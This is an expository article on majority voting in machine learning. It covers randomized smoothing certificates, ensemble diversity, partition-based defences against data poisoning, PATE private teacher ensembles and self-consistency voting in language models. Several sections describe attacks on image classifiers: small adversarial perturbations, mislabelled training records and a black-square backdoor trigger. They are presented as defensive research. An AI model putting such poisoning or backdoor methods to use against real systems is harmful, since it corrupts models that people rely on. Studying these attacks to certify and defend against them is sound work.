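The formula assumes the worst classifier that could have produced the votes. An attacker who moves the picture in some direction gains most if all the losing votes come from copies on the far side of a flat boundary in that direction. If the winner has 99% of the votes, this boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the picture. Moving the picture by a distance r brings it r/σ standard deviations closer, which reduces the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). With σ at 0.5, a move of 0.5 reduces the share from 99% to 91%, a move of 1 reduces it to 63%, and a move of 1.16 produces a tie. Cohen and colleagues prove that no classifier with the same votes can do worse. If the vote is tied, the worst-case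 boundary passes through the picture, so the smallest move could change the answer.

For an ensemble of fixed members, the margin alone does not show how far the input must move to change the winner. In smoothing, the vote share does guarantee a distance, because the votes are cast on altered copies of the picture. But the guaranteed distance can be much smaller than the true one. For example, a classifier might divide all possible pictures into stripes much thinner than the noise, with 51% of the space labelled "cat" and 49% "dog". The vote is then about 51–49 wherever the picture moves, so "cat" always wins, yet the certified distance is only 0.01.

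With more than two answers, the full formula uses the runner-up's probability as well:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p of the winner) − Φ⁻¹(p of the runner-up)).

An answer with 40% of the votes therefore has a certified distance of 0.15 if the runner-up has 20% and σ is 0.5. The standard procedure is simpler and more cautious. It counts all the other votes as votes for the runner-up, so it would abstain here.

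### Sampling error and abstention

Nobody can calculate the true vote probability of a large neural network exactly, so engineers estimate it from a sample of noisy copies of the picture. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 copies to guess the winner, then 100,000 new ones to estimate its share of the vote. They then calculate a lower limit on that share with 99.9% confidence and use it in the formula instead of the observed share. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

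Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited distance, because some copies outside the sample might have voted differently. The table shows the largest distance that each number of copies can certify when σ is 0.5.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on the winner's share | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

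The classifier needs fewer copies to return an answer without a certificate. It abstains if a statistical test shows that the winner's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. With two possible answers and a 0.1% significance level, the winner needs 67% of 100 votes, but only about 52% of 10,000. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues found that the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

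More copies help on most close votes, but the number required grows quickly as the vote approaches a tie. If the winner's true share is 51%, the test still abstains about nine times in ten with 10,000 copies. With 27,000 copies, it identifies the winner about half the time. If the true share is 50.1%, reaching that same success rate takes about 2.7 million copies.

An attacker can also exploit the abstentions. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change just inside the certified distance cannot reverse the true vote, but it may bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier abstains on most samples. Abstaining may be safe for a photo album, but a self-driving car has to act even when its classifier gives no answer.

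### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy has risen since 2019, largely because of better base classifiers. An ordinary network does badly on noisy pictures unless it has trained on them. Later systems often use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that has learned to remove noise, to clean each copy before an off-the-shelf classifier labels it. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested such systems on ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies per picture. The table shows the percentage of pictures whose correct label was certified to at least each distance. The 2019 results are from Cohen and colleagues, who used 100,000 copies and the best noise level for each distance.

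| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing in 2019 | – | 49 | 37 | – | 19 |
| With denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| With denoising, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Noise level chosen per picture | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The zero at distance 2 is due to the limited number of samples. When σ is 0.5, even a unanimous vote across 10,000 noisy copies can certify a distance of only 1.60. More noise allows larger distances to be certified, but it also hides detail in the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes at short distances.

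Sun and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by choosing a noise level for each picture. A second smoothed network chooses the level and certifies how far the picture can be altered without changing that choice. The final certified distance is the smaller of the two networks' distances. The second network can also choose between several classifiers, without the flaw that makes cascades unsafe, because the choice of classifier has its own certificate. At distance 1.0, the method certified 48% of pictures, compared with 41% for the best earlier method that adapts the noise. But on ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 was still better at every distance up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 was better at 2.0. The method's advantage is that one system works at all of these distances.

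Smoothing is still slow. On one graphics card, certifying a small CIFAR-10 picture with 10,000 copies took Sun and colleagues 14 seconds with the standard method and 23 seconds with theirs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid most of this work by approximating how noise would affect the network's output. They report that this cuts the computation per picture nearly tenfold and makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. Their method also works with networks that were never trained on noisy pictures. However, the certificates rely on an approximation that treats part of the network as linear near the picture.

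*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a method that is faster than ordinary smoothing but gives a weaker guarantee. For ImageNet, ordinary smoothing used 50 copies of each picture to choose the answer and 1,950 to certify it. The new method replaces the 1,950 with a single run of the network and compares a score with a threshold. It sets the threshold using a sample of unlabelled pictures, so that the share of future pictures on which it approves an answer flipped by a small change is at most 5% on average. At a distance of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of pictures with 2,000 runs each. The new method approved 56% with 51 runs each, and its measured error rate was 2.3%.

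The 5% is a share of all pictures. If the method approves 56% of them, as many as 9% of the approved answers could be wrong in this way without violating the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't apply separately to each type of picture, so these errors could be concentrated on ambiguous ones. A user who needs more certified answers can run the full procedure whenever the quick check rejects a picture. Doing so certified 72% of pictures with an average of 829 runs, although the guarantee still holds only on average.

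Ordinary smoothing certified an answer for 70% of the pictures, but only 56% of the pictures had a certified answer that was correct. One certified answer in five was therefore wrong, and no change to the picture smaller than 0.14 would have corrected it. All the noisy copies go through the same classifier, so if it has learned to confuse two breeds of dog, voting on more copies will make the mistake more certain.

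### Pictures that divide architectures

Networks of different designs may not share such a confusion. *Consensus vs. Controversy* (Lee, 2026), from the computer vision conference CVPR, compares 12 pretrained networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The networks belong to three families: convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches; vision transformers, which relate each patch to all the others; and multilayer perceptrons, which use simpler layers to mix information within and between patches. Their average accuracy was about 80%. Networks agreed more often within a family than across families, and two networks that were both wrong were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same family.

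Lee ranked the pictures by how much the networks' confidence in their top answers varied. The "controversial" pictures are the 10% that varied most, and the "consensus" pictures are the 10% that varied least. Average variation was about 4.5 times as large in the controversial group. These groups do not correspond exactly to close and wide votes. A picture could count as controversial if all 12 networks answered "cat" with confidences ranging from 30% to 95%, while one that split the networks between "cat" and "fox" would count as consensus if they were all 50% confident.

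All 12 networks were right on 56.4% of the pictures and all were wrong on 7.3%, so a method that picks one of their answers can be right on at most 92.7%. This limit was 98.6% for consensus pictures and 89.7% for controversial ones. The overall limit is far above the average accuracy of 80%, but reaching it would require picking a correct answer whenever at least one network gave it, even when most were wrong.

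Two other numbers in Lee's supplementary material need correcting. It gives 9.7% as the share of consensus pictures that all 12 networks got right, and 1.0% as the share of controversial pictures that all 12 got wrong. Both numbers make sense as shares of the whole dataset, of which each group is a tenth. On that reading, all 12 networks were right on about 97% of the consensus pictures and wrong on about 10% of the controversial ones, which agrees with the 10.3% implied by the ceiling of 89.7%.

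The study also examined calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The networks were close to this on consensus pictures but overconfident on controversial ones, especially at confidences above 0.8. This is probably due in part to how the controversial pictures were selected. A picture can enter that group because one network is 95% confident while the others are near 30%, and in such cases the outlier is often wrong. Adjusting each network's confidence reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.7 to 1.0 percentage points across all pictures. The gap on controversial pictures could still be large after this adjustment, and soft voting would then give an overconfident network too much influence.

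Wide agreement also did not guarantee a correct answer. On 2,271 pictures, or 4.5% of the dataset, at least ten of the 12 networks agreed on an answer that contradicted the official label, with an average confidence of at least 0.6. Some of these labels are probably mistakes, and some pictures contain several objects that could each be the right answer, but the rest are errors the networks share.

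Other studies of image models also find higher accuracy where models agree, but how often they agree depends heavily on the pictures. In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026), two convolutional networks agreed on 396 of 403 plant images and were at least 99% accurate on those. On a harder collection, two such networks disagreed on 41.7% of images, and both were wrong on 57 images. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) measures agreement by whether three models rank the same other pictures as most similar to a given one, rather than by counting votes. All three models gave the right label for 68% of the pictures with high agreement and 24% of those with low agreement.

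### When diversity helps against a perturbation

None of these comparisons altered the pictures, so they do not show whether a mixed ensemble is harder to attack. Two networks can make different mistakes on ordinary photographs and still be vulnerable to the same small change. A diverse ensemble resists a change only if its members flip in different directions, as in the triangle. Deng and Mu describe several training methods that aim for this. One calculates the direction in which a small change to the picture most harms each member, and penalises the ensemble if those directions are similar.

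Different directions help only if the majority wins by more than one vote. Suppose nine linear classifiers vote between two answers, each is one unit from flipping, and the directions that flip them are at right angles. At 9–0, an attacker has to flip five members, which takes a change of √5, or 2.24 units. At 7–2, flipping three takes √3, or 1.73. At 5–4, flipping one is enough, so the ensemble is no more robust than a single member. If the nine directions were identical, a change of one unit would defeat even the unanimous vote.

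Too much emphasis on diversity can leave members weak. Deng and Mu note that a member may be easy to fool on some pictures because its training relied on the others to compensate. If the others are not strong enough, the ensemble fails. Their method divides the hardest altered pictures among the members for training and adds a penalty aimed at the weakest member. It improved existing ensemble defences by up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also prove that averaging two networks gives fewer errors than using one on pairs of similar pictures from different classes, under assumptions that include each network already handling such pairs reasonably well.

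*Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes a method for finding images on which two models disagree. It starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until the models confidently give it different labels, which means at least one is wrong. The search can fail if both models divide possible images into classes the same way. Any change that alters one model's label then also alters the other's, so adding the second model to an ensemble does not make it more robust.

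## Classifiers trained on separate parts of the data

An attacker who can't alter the photograph being classified may still be able to alter the examples that a classifier learns from, which is called data poisoning. The threat is realistic because developers often collect training examples from the web, where anyone can post a mislabelled picture. Voting offers protection if each classifier learns from a separate part of the data, because a bad record then reaches only one of them. The same arrangement can also hide whether a particular person's record was in the data.

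### One record, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into parts that share no records, trains one classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. The part a record goes into depends only on the record itself. For photographs, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder, so with 50 parts a photograph whose values add up to 300,017 goes into part 17. If the parts depended on the order of the records, deleting the first record could move all the others to different parts. Training must also produce the same classifier from the same part every time, so they sort the records and fix the random numbers.

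When each classifier trains on a separate part of the data, adding or deleting a record affects only one classifier and changes at most one vote. But in bagging, about 64 of 101 classifiers train on any given record, so in the worst case deleting it could reverse even a unanimous vote.

Let n₁ be the winner's votes and n₂ the runner-up's. The ensemble keeps its answer under any set of insertions and deletions that numbers at most

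⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋.

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it goes to the runner-up. With more than two answers, the rival with the largest n₂ + t counts as the runner-up.

If ties go to the original winner, a 40–10 vote tolerates 15 insertions or deletions, because 15 switched votes produce a 25–25 tie, and a 26–24 vote tolerates one. If ties go to the runner-up, the limits are 14 and zero. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered record may belong in a different part. Under either tie rule, the 40–10 vote is guaranteed to survive only seven altered records, and the 26–24 vote is not guaranteed to survive one.

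The guarantee for subbagging allowed for a few harmful removals, but this one holds whichever records the attacker chooses. It also covers future attacks, because it doesn't depend on how a bad record affects a member.

### What small parts cost

An ensemble of k members cannot tolerate more than k/2 changes, so a stronger guarantee requires more parts, which leaves each member with fewer examples. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test photographs still had a certified right answer.

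| Parts | Photographs per part | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

With 1,000 parts, the vote was right on fewer than half the photographs even without an attack. The weaker classifiers also produced closer votes. A vote needs a margin of about 18 out of 50 to tolerate nine changes, but only about ten out of 250 to tolerate five.

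The vote loses less accuracy on easier tasks. With 3,000 parts of about 20 handwritten digits each, the average classifier was right only 49.5% of the time, but the vote was right 93.4% of the time and, for half the test digits, tolerated 509 changes. The classifiers' mistakes were spread over nine wrong digits, so the right digit usually still got the most votes.

Splitting the data greatly reduces accuracy on harder tasks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used small versions of the ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 classes. One network trained on all the data was right 52.5% of the time. The vote was right 35.9% of the time with three parts and 18.3% with 16 parts. With 16 parts, the average member was right 10.9% of the time. Wang and Feizi made the members' networks narrower to save computing time, but this explains little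 of the fall in accuracy. With four parts, the members were right 24.0% of the time, while a network of the same width trained on all the data was right 50.7% of the time.

Wang and Feizi suggest a way to choose the number of parts before training the whole ensemble. An engineer finds out how many examples a single model needs for acceptable accuracy, then divides the size of the dataset by that number. If a model needs 5,000 examples and there are 50,000, the data can support about ten parts. A learning method that needs fewer examples would allow more parts, and therefore a stronger guarantee. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learning method comes within a constant factor of the best robustness any defence could achieve.

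### A run-off between the leading answers

In a simple vote, members that chose neither of the two leading answers do not help decide between them. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every member votes for whichever of the two it scored higher.

Suppose 50 members give 20 votes to "cat", 16 to "dog" and the other 14 to five other answers, none of which gets more than three. If ties go to "cat", it is certain to keep winning a simple vote only if no more than two members change their votes. If 11 of the 14 remaining members score "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins the run-off 31–19, and at least seven members would have to change for "dog" to win.

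The certificate also has to cover the attacker's other options. The attacker could eliminate "cat" in the first round by pushing two other answers ahead of it, which takes at least nine changes here. The attacker could also replace "dog" with an opponent that more members prefer to "cat". An answer with three votes needs at least seven changes to overtake "dog", so the run-off tolerates six changes in all, three times as many as the simple vote.

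In the tests, the improvement was smaller. Rezaei and colleagues compared their method with Finite Aggregation, which Wang, Levine and Feizi introduced in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). Finite Aggregation uses each record to train several members of a much larger ensemble. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 photographs with a certified correct answer when each model learned from a fiftieth of the data. All three methods train about 1,600 models.

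| Method | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Aggregation | 61.3 | 50.3 | 36.0 | 19.9 |
| Finite Aggregation with a run-off | 62.6 | 52.6 | 38.8 | 22.0 |
| 32 models averaged on each part, with a run-off | 66.0 | 61.5 | 56.1 | 47.6 |

The run-off itself added between one and three percentage points here. Most of the gain in the last row comes from averaging 32 models on each part, which makes the 50 votes depend less on the randomness of training. But the run-off requires no extra training. Plain partition voting with a run-off certified more photographs than Finite Aggregation at 15 or more changes, with a thirty-second of the training. The run-off can slightly lower accuracy when there is no attack, because members that are poor at classifying a photograph still vote in the second round.

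### When one bad record is not enough

A single bad record often can't change a member's vote, though all these guarantees assume it can. Wang and Feizi tested this by adding a black square to some training photographs and changing their labels to one chosen class, to teach a network to give that label whenever the square appeared. With 32 altered photographs, the attack succeeded on 70% of test photographs against a single network but on only 23% against a vote of 16 members, each of which had received about two of them. A vote of 16 can never be guaranteed to withstand more than eight such changes. With 384 altered photographs, or about 24 per member, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the vote and 98% against the single network. Most members had evidently learned the same false rule by then, so voting could not correct it.

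The designer can use this to give a stronger guarantee if they know how many bad records it takes to change each member's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) does this for attackers who can change labels but not photographs. Suppose ten members vote 7–3, with ties going to the winner, so that three of the seven must switch to change the result. The usual formula guarantees that two changed labels are harmless. If the seven members take 5, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 changed labels to switch, a successful attack needs at least 5 + 5 + 8 = 18, so 17 are harmless.

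The label changes needed to change each member's vote add up because no two members share a label. When an attacker alters the input instead, one change affects every member, so the distance bound can use only the third-smallest number, which here is 8. With more than two possible answers, moving some votes to a third answer may take fewer label changes, though each such move reduces the margin by one instead of two. Finding the combination that takes the fewest label changes is then a version of the knapsack problem, and the paper solves it efficiently.

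Counting the labels that must be changed to change one member's vote is harder. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that an extremely wide neural network behaves like a much simpler model. With suitable training settings and two classes, labelled +1 and −1, its answer is the sign of a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on the photographs but not on the labels. If five labels contribute 3, 3, 2, 1 and −1, the total is 8. Changing the first label reduces the total to 2, and changing the second as well reduces it to −4, so two changes reverse the answer. Changing the largest contributions first always requires the fewest changes. For ten classes, they calculate upper and lower limits for each member, and the resulting limits for the ensemble nearly coincide.

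On CIFAR-10, the majority vote of ten such classifiers withstood 219 changed training labels on half the photographs it classified correctly. The usual formula could guarantee at most five. With 1,000 classifiers, the number fell to 173 and the new method gave no improvement over the usual formula, because each classifier was trained on only 50 photographs and a single changed label could be enough to change it.

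Ten parts are not always better. In 2020 Levine and Feizi had already certified half of all CIFAR-10 test photographs against 392 changed labels, using 1,000 classifiers. These classifiers first learned to recognise useful features from all the photographs, without labels, which made them 75.8% accurate with 50 labels each. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the same features but different classifiers. In their method, the advantage of fewer parts also depended on training settings that limit the influence of individual labels.

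Their results raise the question of whether to split the data at all. A single very wide network trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some correct answers certified against 1,000 changed labels, twice as many as 1,000 voting members could guarantee against under the usual formula. However, the new calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network it is an approximation that improves with width, whereas the usual formula holds for any kind of member.

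### Teachers that vote on private data

Hospitals could train a useful classifier on patients' records, but an attacker can sometimes recover training records from a published model. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) addresses this with a method called Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). Classifiers called teachers each learn from a separate part of the private data, then vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples. A new model, called the student, learns from those labels and is the only model published.

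Each person's record can affect only one teacher's vote, so removing it can change the winning label only when the vote is close. Suppose 250 teachers vote on a handwritten digit, with 101 votes for "3", 100 for "8" and the rest for other digits. If removing one person's record makes one teacher switch from "3" to "8", the published label becomes "8". Someone who knew all the other records could then tell from the label whether that person's record was included.

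PATE therefore adds random noise to each count before choosing the winner. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 40, the chance that "3" finishes ahead of "8" falls from 50.7% to 49.3% when the teacher switches. With a vote of 220 to 20, it would fall only from 99.980% to 99.977%. Either change is hard to detect from a single label, but the information that close votes reveal adds up over many labels.

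The usual measure of this privacy loss is ε, from a standard called differential privacy. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small failure probability. An ε of 2 allows a factor of about 7, and an ε of 8 a factor of about 3,000. For 100 labels on handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues calculated an ε of 5.80 when they assumed any vote might be close, and 2.04 when they used the actual margins.

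*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes the later version, which doesn't answer when agreement is low. It adds noise to the leading answer's count and gives a label only if the result reaches a threshold, usually 60–80% of the number of teachers. The student can skip unlabeled examples and learn from others. Skipping close votes also improves the labels, since those votes are more often wrong.

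| Task | Version | Labels given | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2016 | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 2018 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 2016 | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | 2018 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| 150 printed symbols | 2016 | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
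| 150 printed symbols | 2018 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Part of the improvement comes from using Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often than the noise in the original version. For the printed symbols, the threshold was only 1,000 of 5,000 teachers, so the ensemble answered 10,762 of 12,000 questions and left unanswered only those with the weakest agreement. In another run with a threshold of 3,500, it answered about 3,400 of 6,000 questions, with an ε of about 0.59. The threshold check also uses the private votes, so it adds to the privacy loss. In the experiments with the higher threshold, it accounted for a third to a half of the total.

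PATE, like other partition methods, has difficulty with small parts. Adding teachers widens the vote margin in absolute terms, so the vote can withstand more noise, but each teacher learns from less data. In the 2016 experiments on handwritten digits, 250 teachers averaged 83.9% accuracy and their noisy vote reached 93.2%. The student reached 98.0% because it also learned from thousands of unlabelled digits.

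Like the usual formula for poisoning, the privacy calculation is based on the cautious assumption that one record could change a teacher's vote in any way. Papernot and colleagues expected that knowing how the teachers learn might allow a stronger guarantee, much as it later did for changed labels.

On the printed symbols, the student was about seven percentage points less accurate than a model trained directly on the private data. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this is because some symbols are rare and at least 10% of the images have wrong labels. Teachers tend to disagree on unusual examples like these. Refusing to answer on close votes protects the private records that influence them, but leaves the student with few labels for unusual cases.

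## One language model asked the same question many times

PATE's teachers differ because each learns from different records. An engineer can also build an ensemble from a single language model by sampling many answers to the same question and returning the most common one. This method is called self-consistency. The votes all come from the same trained model, so they differ only by chance.

A language model can give different answers to the same question because chance affects which words it writes. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, while higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. One early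 choice can change the rest of a calculation, so the same model may reach 12 on one attempt and 15 on the next. Engineers usually let the model write out its reasoning each time, then count only the final answers as votes.

For a fixed model, prompt and temperature, each final answer has a fixed probability. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem with 12 on 55% of attempts, with 15 on 30%, and with something else on the rest. Each sample is an independent draw from this distribution. But the samples all share whatever the model has learned wrongly, as do one image classifier's labels for noisy copies of an image.

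### What more votes settle

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this fact to prove that a wrong answer eventually wins the vote if it is more likely than the right one. In the table, the model answers one yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. The last column shows how often two separate batches of samples would return different answers, and this rate is the same for both questions.

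| Votes | Right on the first question | Right on the second question | Two batches disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 45.6% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 26.7% | 39.1% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 26.0% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 4.1% |

More votes make the answer to the first question more accurate and the second less accurate, but they make both answers more stable by the same amount. As with the nine classifiers, the votes alone don't show which kind of question was asked.

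### Vote-accuracy curves

A set of test questions usually contains both easy and hard ones. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, defines the "vote-accuracy curve" as the average accuracy over all questions at each number of votes. A second paper by the same author, *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026), works out every shape the curve can take when there are two possible answers. One of its mixtures has 60% easy questions, each with a 0.8 chance of a right answer, and 40% hard ones, each with a 0.3 chance.

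| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 62.8% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 1.7% | 60.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Overall accuracy rises at first and then falls, although accuracy on each kind of question moves in only one direction. Two extra votes can change the result only where the earlier votes split by one. If a question has success probability q, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the accuracy on it by

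C × (q(1 − q))ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q − 1),

where C depends on the number of votes but not on the question. The value of q(1 − q) is 0.16 for the easy questions and 0.21 for the hard ones, so the gain on easy questions dies away faster than the loss on hard ones. Going from one vote to three adds 5.8 percentage points from the easy questions and takes away 3.4 through the hard ones. Between five votes and seven, the gain and the loss are both about 1.5 points. After that the loss is larger, because the easy questions hardly ever produce a one-vote margin any more, while the hard ones still do.

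Liu cites a 2024 observation that the accuracy of GPT-3.5 on physics questions rose and then fell as the number of votes grew. Other mixtures make accuracy dip before it recovers, and some curves change direction infinitely often, although the rises and falls never total more than 50 percentage points. This makes it risky to extend a curve beyond the data. With five recorded answers to each question, an engineer can estimate the accuracy of one, three or five votes, but those answers don't generally determine the accuracy of seven, however many questions there are.

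Two answers per question can be enough to show whether voting is worthwhile. Liu proves that a majority vote of three answers is certain to beat a single answer, on average, if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Suppose a model gets both answers right on 70% of test questions, exactly one right on 22% and neither on 8%. Its single-answer accuracy is 81%, and a vote of three must raise that to at least 82.7%. The change can't exceed half the rate at which the two answers disagree, or 11 points here.

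Models that nearly always repeat themselves therefore gain almost nothing from voting. In Liu's experiments, two answers from Qwen2.5-7B at low temperature disagreed on only 0.6% of items in a task about whether a sentence answers a question, so neither three nor five votes could add even half a point. Raising the temperature creates more disagreement, but it can also make single answers worse. When Liu raised it from 0.2 to 2.0 for Llama 3.1-8B on another task, single-answer accuracy fell, while the gain from five votes rose from −0.06 to 2.57 points. Newer models can also have little to gain. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents and found that voting among three answers to the same request changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points. The votes overruled some isolated right answers as well as some isolated wrong ones.

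### Hard science questions

Voting can greatly change accuracy on individual questions while barely changing the average. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested repeated sampling on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small, older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered every question 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna counted voting as harmful on a question if a vote of 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer.

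Bahuguna drew the hypotheses from 47 of the questions and published them, with fixed thresholds, before analysing the other 151. The main prediction was that voting would do harm on at least a third of those 151. It did harm on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Over all 198 questions, the rates were 56.6% and 65.7%.

Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting can lower accuracy on a question by no more than its single-answer accuracy, which is usually low when the most likely answer is wrong. Suppose single answers are right 20% of the time on six questions where a wrong answer is most likely, and 60% of the time on four others. With enough votes, accuracy falls to zero on the six and rises to 100% on the four. The average goes from 36% to 40%, even though voting lowers accuracy on most of the questions.

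The result for Llama is less surprising than it sounds. If a model knew nothing about four-option questions, its most likely answer would be wrong on about three quarters of them, and voting would do harm on all of those. Qwen is better evidence because it was clearly above the 25% expected from chance. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of loss with two smaller versions of GPT-4.1 on hard GPQA questions. On one group, GPT-4.1-nano's single answers were right about 13% of the time, and voting lowered its accuracy by nine percentage points.

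Bahuguna also tested whether a signal that takes little compute could show when to rely on a vote. One rule took eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it used the full vote of 64 samples. Qwen's accuracy was 36.8% with this rule and 36.9% when it always used 64 samples. The rule saved about a third of the samples but did not prevent the harm.

The design partly explains this failure. When six of eight samples agree, a vote of 64 will usually return the same answer, so the rule could hardly have performed much differently from always voting. But agreement was also poor evidence of accuracy. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than on questions where fewer than half the samples agreed. Bahuguna leaves the reason for this as an open problem.

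The second rule used entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each token as it writes. If the average entropy of four samples was low, the rule returned their most common answer, and otherwise it used 64 samples. The rule failed because average entropy measured how predictable the prose was, rather than how uncertain the model was about the answer. Qwen's responses averaged about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, and average entropy was 0.2232 with the answer included and 0.2237 without it. An earlier version of the paper gave a single explanation for both failures, which Bahuguna has since withdrawn.

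Measuring confidence at the answer itself was no better for choosing between samples. When one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the next option, apparently because the reasoning written beforehand had settled the choice. Across different questions, right answers were a little more likely than wrong ones to have high confidence, but Bahuguna found no detectable difference among answers to the same question. Giving confident samples more weight, as soft voting does, would therefore probably not help, though Bahuguna did not test such a rule.

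Larger models also repeat their mistakes. Bahuguna cites results on financial questions from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were correct about 90% of the time. On 60% of the questions they got wrong, their answers to reworded versions were at least 80% consistent.

### When a second batch picks a different winner

If the samples are independent draws, a wide margin should at least make the answer repeatable. Zhang and colleagues tested this with published data from GPT-4.1-mini. For each question, they checked whether two batches of 50 samples had the same most common answer. They used 178 GPQA questions and 175 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

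| Questions | Share of one batch behind its winner | Other batch had a different winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 28–72% | 64% |
| GPQA | 72–98% | 44% |
| GPQA | 98% or more | 17% |
| AIME | 6–28% | 91% |
| AIME | 28–84% | 79% |
| AIME | 84% or more | 78% |

Overall, the winner changed on 40% of the GPQA questions and 82% of the AIME problems. Close votes were less stable, as expected, but winners with wide margins also changed far too often for random sampling to explain. If an answer has a probability of 0.9, a batch of 50 will practically never produce a different winner. Even at 0.72, fewer than one batch in a thousand would.

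Zhang and colleagues warn that the batches were not exact replications. The data came from 53 people on a graduate course who each wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the temperature or the exact version of the model. The two batches for a question also came from different parts of the collection, one of which had lower accuracy on AIME, though excluding that part only lowered the AIME rate from 82% to 80%. The rates show how often the winner changed between loosely similar set-ups, and most of those changes must come from something that affected a whole batch, such as the prompt.

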